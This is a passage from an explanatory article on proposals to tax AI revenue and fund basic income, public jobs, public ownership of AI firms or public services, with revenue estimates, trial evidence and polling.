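| 3% | 6% | $6.4 billion | $24 |
| 50% | 56% | $50 billion | $185 |
| 100% | 75% | $56 billion | $208 |
| 200% | 89% | $50 billion | $185 |
| 760% | 99% | $23 billion | $86 |

Revenue peaks at $208 a year per adult, when the rate is 100%. Above that rate, each increase drives away so many customers that the government collects less. The last row uses the rate from the previous section at which an $80,000 analyst becomes cheaper than $10,000 of AI. A tax that high would protect many analysts from replacement but would raise less than half as much as the 100% tax.

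If customers cared less about price, the tax would raise more and protect fewer jobs. If they bought the same amount at any price, the 100% tax would raise the full $225 billion but save no analysts' jobs.

Casar argues that an AI tax would raise more money as job losses grew, even before AI companies made a profit. This is an advantage over the corporate income tax, but it depends on AI staying expensive, because a tax on revenue rises and falls with the price of AI, not with the pay that workers lose.

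When an unmarried bookkeeper earning $60,000 a year loses their job, the government loses about $14,000 a year in income and payroll tax. If a $5,000 software subscription replaces the bookkeeper, the 3% tax raises $150. It would take the tax on 80 such subscriptions to pay one unemployed bookkeeper $12,000. The ordinary corporate tax could raise much more. If the employer is a corporation and keeps the $55,000 it saves as profit, it owes $11,550 on that profit.

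Congress could avoid much of the conflict by using different taxes for the two purposes. It could cut payroll taxes on the workers it most wants firms to hire, and fund cash payments by taxing profits or consumption.

### What people did with $1,000 a month

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the closest test of Yang's payment. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000 a year before the trial. They were assigned to the two groups at random, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the money.

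Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the results on work in 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or roughly eight days a year. They were also two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. The researchers had hoped the money might let people hold out for better jobs, but they found no clear improvement in job quality.

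Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on food, rent and transport. They also gave more help to friends and relatives. Their stress fell and they had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these gains had mostly faded by the second. They used more medical care, including hospital visits, yet neither their own reports nor blood tests showed better physical health.

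Most recipients didn't stop working, so the common fear that $1,000 a month would make people idle looks exaggerated. But the payments did reduce work, and they didn't transform recipients' health or careers. For someone who has lost a job to AI, though, the main benefit may simply be help paying for basics such as groceries.

A three-year trial can't settle how people would respond to a permanent payment. Someone who knows the money will stop has good reason to keep a job, which would make the trial understate how many people would quit. Others may have treated the three years as their one chance to work less, which would make it overstate the effect on work.

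The trial also gave money to only 1,000 people, too few to affect rents, wages or the price of child care. If everyone in a city received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise the rent, and restaurants might have to pay more to find staff. No one in Texas or Illinois paid a new tax to fund the trial, either. Most importantly for Yang's argument, participants could find work fairly easily for most of those three years, so the trial is weak evidence of how a basic income would affect a 50-year-old accountant in a country where firms have stopped hiring accountants.

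Unlike the trial, Alaska's oil dividend is permanent and goes to nearly all residents. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in a 2018 study that the dividend hadn't reduced employment overall, though it had increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Extra spending in local shops may have created enough jobs to make up for the people who worked less. The dividend is far smaller than Yang's payment, however, so this evidence is encouraging but doesn't closely match his proposal.

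### Public jobs instead of checks

The choice of who gets the money matters more when there isn't much of it. A 3% tax on $225 billion could fund any one of these:

| Use of $6.75 billion a year | What it would fund |
|---|---|
| Equal payments to every adult | $25 each |
| $12,000 each for people who have lost their jobs | About 560,000 people |
| Public jobs that cost $60,000 each | About 112,000 jobs |

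Casar, whose AI tax bill would fund public jobs, rejects a basic income for a different reason. In a New York Times interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he said he found "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic". He argues that most Americans want worthwhile work and that the country has plenty of it, such as caring for old people, repairing infrastructure and teaching children. His model is the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. He also supports retraining, but thinks it would be inadequate on its own during mass unemployment.

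His bill, H.R. 10044, would set up a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. According to PolicyRisk, states, local governments, tribes, schools and many nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, health and housing. The agency would favor permanent, full-time jobs, and a human would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the money could go to training. According to Rep. Casar's office, the teachers' union AFT supports the bill.

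Casar wants to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and to adjust the tax rate until it raises enough to pay for them. Goldman's Elsie Peng estimated a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month. At that pace, the program would need to employ about 192,000 people after a year. At $60,000 each, they would cost $11.5 billion, which would take a tax of about 5% on today's AI revenue. At the slowest pace consistent with Yang's forecast, the program would need 1.3 million jobs and a tax of about 35%. The rate would have to keep rising in later years unless AI revenue grew or people left the program for other work.

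Casar cites the Universal Service Fund as a precedent, and its history gives a reason to worry about that. The fund is paid for by a charge on phone companies, which regulators adjust every quarter to meet the cost of subsidizing phone service. The charge rose from under 6% of the companies' long-distance revenue in 2000 to more than 35% by 2025, largely because that revenue shrank. The rate of an AI tax could rise for the same reason if the price of AI fell quickly or the tax drove customers to models they could run themselves.

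His objection to a basic income is strongest against a payment meant to replace work, and much weaker against $12,000 a year, which Yang himself has described as barely enough to live on. Most people in the OpenResearch trial kept working, and a check doesn't stop anyone from taking a public job. Cash also reaches people a jobs program would miss, such as a woman who has left work to look after her father. But a laid-off accountant with two children needs far more than $12,000, and a decent public job would provide it.

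Whether the jobs would be decent depends on details that are hard to get right. A town can hire more child care workers fairly quickly if it has people who are good with children, but many laid-off accountants won't be suited to that work. The requirement that a human do the main duties could also stop a clinic from using AI where it would serve patients better. These are reasons to start small and see which grants work. The program would have to start small anyway, because a 3% tax would raise only modest revenue.

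### Owning shares in AI companies

Alex Bores and Bernie Sanders want the public to own part of the AI industry. Public ownership fits Yang's complaint about value better than a tax on revenue does, because much of the gain to AI's owners so far has come from rising share prices.

Bores, a New York State Assembly member, released his plan for an "AI Dividend" in April while running for Congress. He calls it an insurance policy. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his memo, which describes payments that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". Economic measures would trigger them automatically, so Congress wouldn't have to agree in the middle of a crisis. Some of the money would also go to retraining and to the public bodies that oversee AI.

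A token tax would provide part of the funding, and the rest would come from changes to the tax code and from warrants. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes the warrants as rights to buy shares in AI companies at a price well above today's. They would be worthless if the companies did only moderately well, but the public would share in the gain if the companies became extremely valuable.

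Suppose the government held warrants to buy 10% of Anthropic at three times the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it went public in November. The government would get nothing unless the company's value passed $4.5 trillion. If it reached $7.5 trillion, the warrants would be worth 10% of the extra $3 trillion, or $300 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $1,100 to each adult. The warrants wouldn't make AI more expensive to use, so they would avoid the conflict between revenue and deterrence, but they would also do nothing to save jobs.

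Bores told Semafor that the country should act now, before a handful of companies have displaced many workers and captured the value. That is a good argument for getting the warrants early, while they are cheap. The trigger is harder to design, because unemployment figures can't reliably show whether AI caused a rise, and Goldman expects automation to speed up in recessions, when ordinary layoffs also rise. A simple trigger that paid out in any deep recession might be better than a more precise one, since economists could spend a year arguing about whether the precise one had been met.

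Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act goes much further. It would make any company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half its stock as a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. The fund couldn't sell the stock, but Congress could spend 5% of its average market value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders expects payments of about $1,000 a person in the first years.

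Giving 340 million people $1,000 each would require $340 billion a year. If that is 5% of the fund's value, the fund would have to hold $6.8 trillion of stock. Because the fund would own half of each AI business, those businesses would have to be worth $13.6 trillion in total. Half of Anthropic, at its $1.5 trillion valuation, would support only about $110 a person. Sanders's estimate therefore also depends on taking half of the AI operations of much larger companies, and on what those operations would be worth as separate businesses.

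Getting cash out of the fund is a bigger problem. It couldn't sell its stock, so Sanders said the money would come from dividends. For Anthropic to pay 5% of its value in dividends, it would have to distribute $75 billion a year to all its shareholders. That is almost as much as its annualized revenue, and the company is roughly breaking even. Many AI companies aren't profitable yet, as Sanders acknowledged, so payments in the first years are very hard to believe.

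The plan would also give the government voting shares, and Sanders wants the fund's seven-member board to use them to stop developments that could cause widespread job losses. This creates a conflict like the one in Yang's plan, because a board that blocks a profitable product protects some workers but lowers the value of the fund that is supposed to support everyone. Investors might also put less money into new AI companies if they expected to lose half. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that companies would have to give up half of any shares they issued later, even those they use to pay employees.

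Public ownership, at least in milder forms, has wider support than an AI tax. President Trump has talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund. But even Sanders, who would take half the industry into public ownership, promises only $1,000 a year, compared with the $1,000 a month Yang promised.

### Health care, education and unemployment insurance

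Senator Elizabeth Warren would spend the money on public services. *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026) proposes universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance. She points out that in a wave of layoffs, many American families would lose their employer-provided health insurance as well as a paycheck.

The cost of health insurance is a serious problem for a basic income. Employer insurance for a family cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. Two parents who lost their jobs would get $24,000 a year from Yang's payment, which wouldn't cover the insurance they had before, let alone rent. Many of these families would pay less for subsidized or public insurance, but Warren's preference for fixing health care first is understandable.

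Her plan depends much less on AI than its title suggests. She wants an excise tax on the electricity that data centers use, but she doesn't give a rate. American data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would have raised less than $2 billion. Universal health care would cost far more. Most of the money would have to come from her other proposed taxes, including a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the wealth tax she proposed in 2021 would raise about $3 trillion over ten years. That is about $300 billion a year, over 40 times what a 3% AI tax would raise now. Other economists expected rich people to avoid much of the wealth tax.

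Warren's approach is therefore more realistic than Yang's about where large sums could come from, but harder to pass. The strongest argument for Yang's payment is its simplicity. A family could use the money for whatever it needed most, and Congress wouldn't have to build a health system or a jobs agency first. That simplicity helps a lot in an emergency, but it matters little when the payment is $25 a year for each adult.

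For the next few years, the best use of a small AI tax is probably to help people who have lost their jobs, through wage insurance or better unemployment benefits. A 10% tax could give nearly 1.9 million people $12,000 a year if AI sales stayed at $225 billion. If job losses later grew as large as Yang predicts, Congress would need a much broader tax, however it spent the money.

### Popular with voters, but not law

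Polls suggest that many voters support taxing AI. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax "large corporations that replace workers with AI" and spend the money on support for workers. Political groups published both polls, and the second question describes the taxpayer in very unsympathetic terms. Voters might be less supportive of a tax that raised the price of their chatbot subscriptions.

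Yang also can't assume that people who support the tax support a basic income. In the June poll, 85% supported large retraining and apprenticeship programs, according to Common Dreams, which is more than supported the tax. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Americans opposed paying every adult $1,000 a month and 45% favored it, though fear of AI may have changed some minds since then.

Yang blames the industry's money for the lack of action. In March he put the AI lobby's funds at $185 million, and in May Casar wrote that AI companies were pouring "hundreds of millions" into elections. Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents made it harder to talk to their executives. The spending makes financial sense for the industry because a 3% tax on $225 billion would cost AI companies or their customers $185 million every ten days.

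But AI companies don't all want the same thing from Congress. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target in 2025 because he supported regulating AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a rival group that supports regulation. A tax also faces obstacles besides lobbying. Republicans control Congress and generally oppose new taxes on business, many economists think taxing AI use is a bad idea, and unemployment is only 4%.

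As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a tax on AI revenue, tokens or computing, and Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans are in control. Governments already collect two related taxes, but neither funds a basic income. Chicago taxes cloud software whether or not it includes AI, and in January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, mainly to take a share of sales to China.
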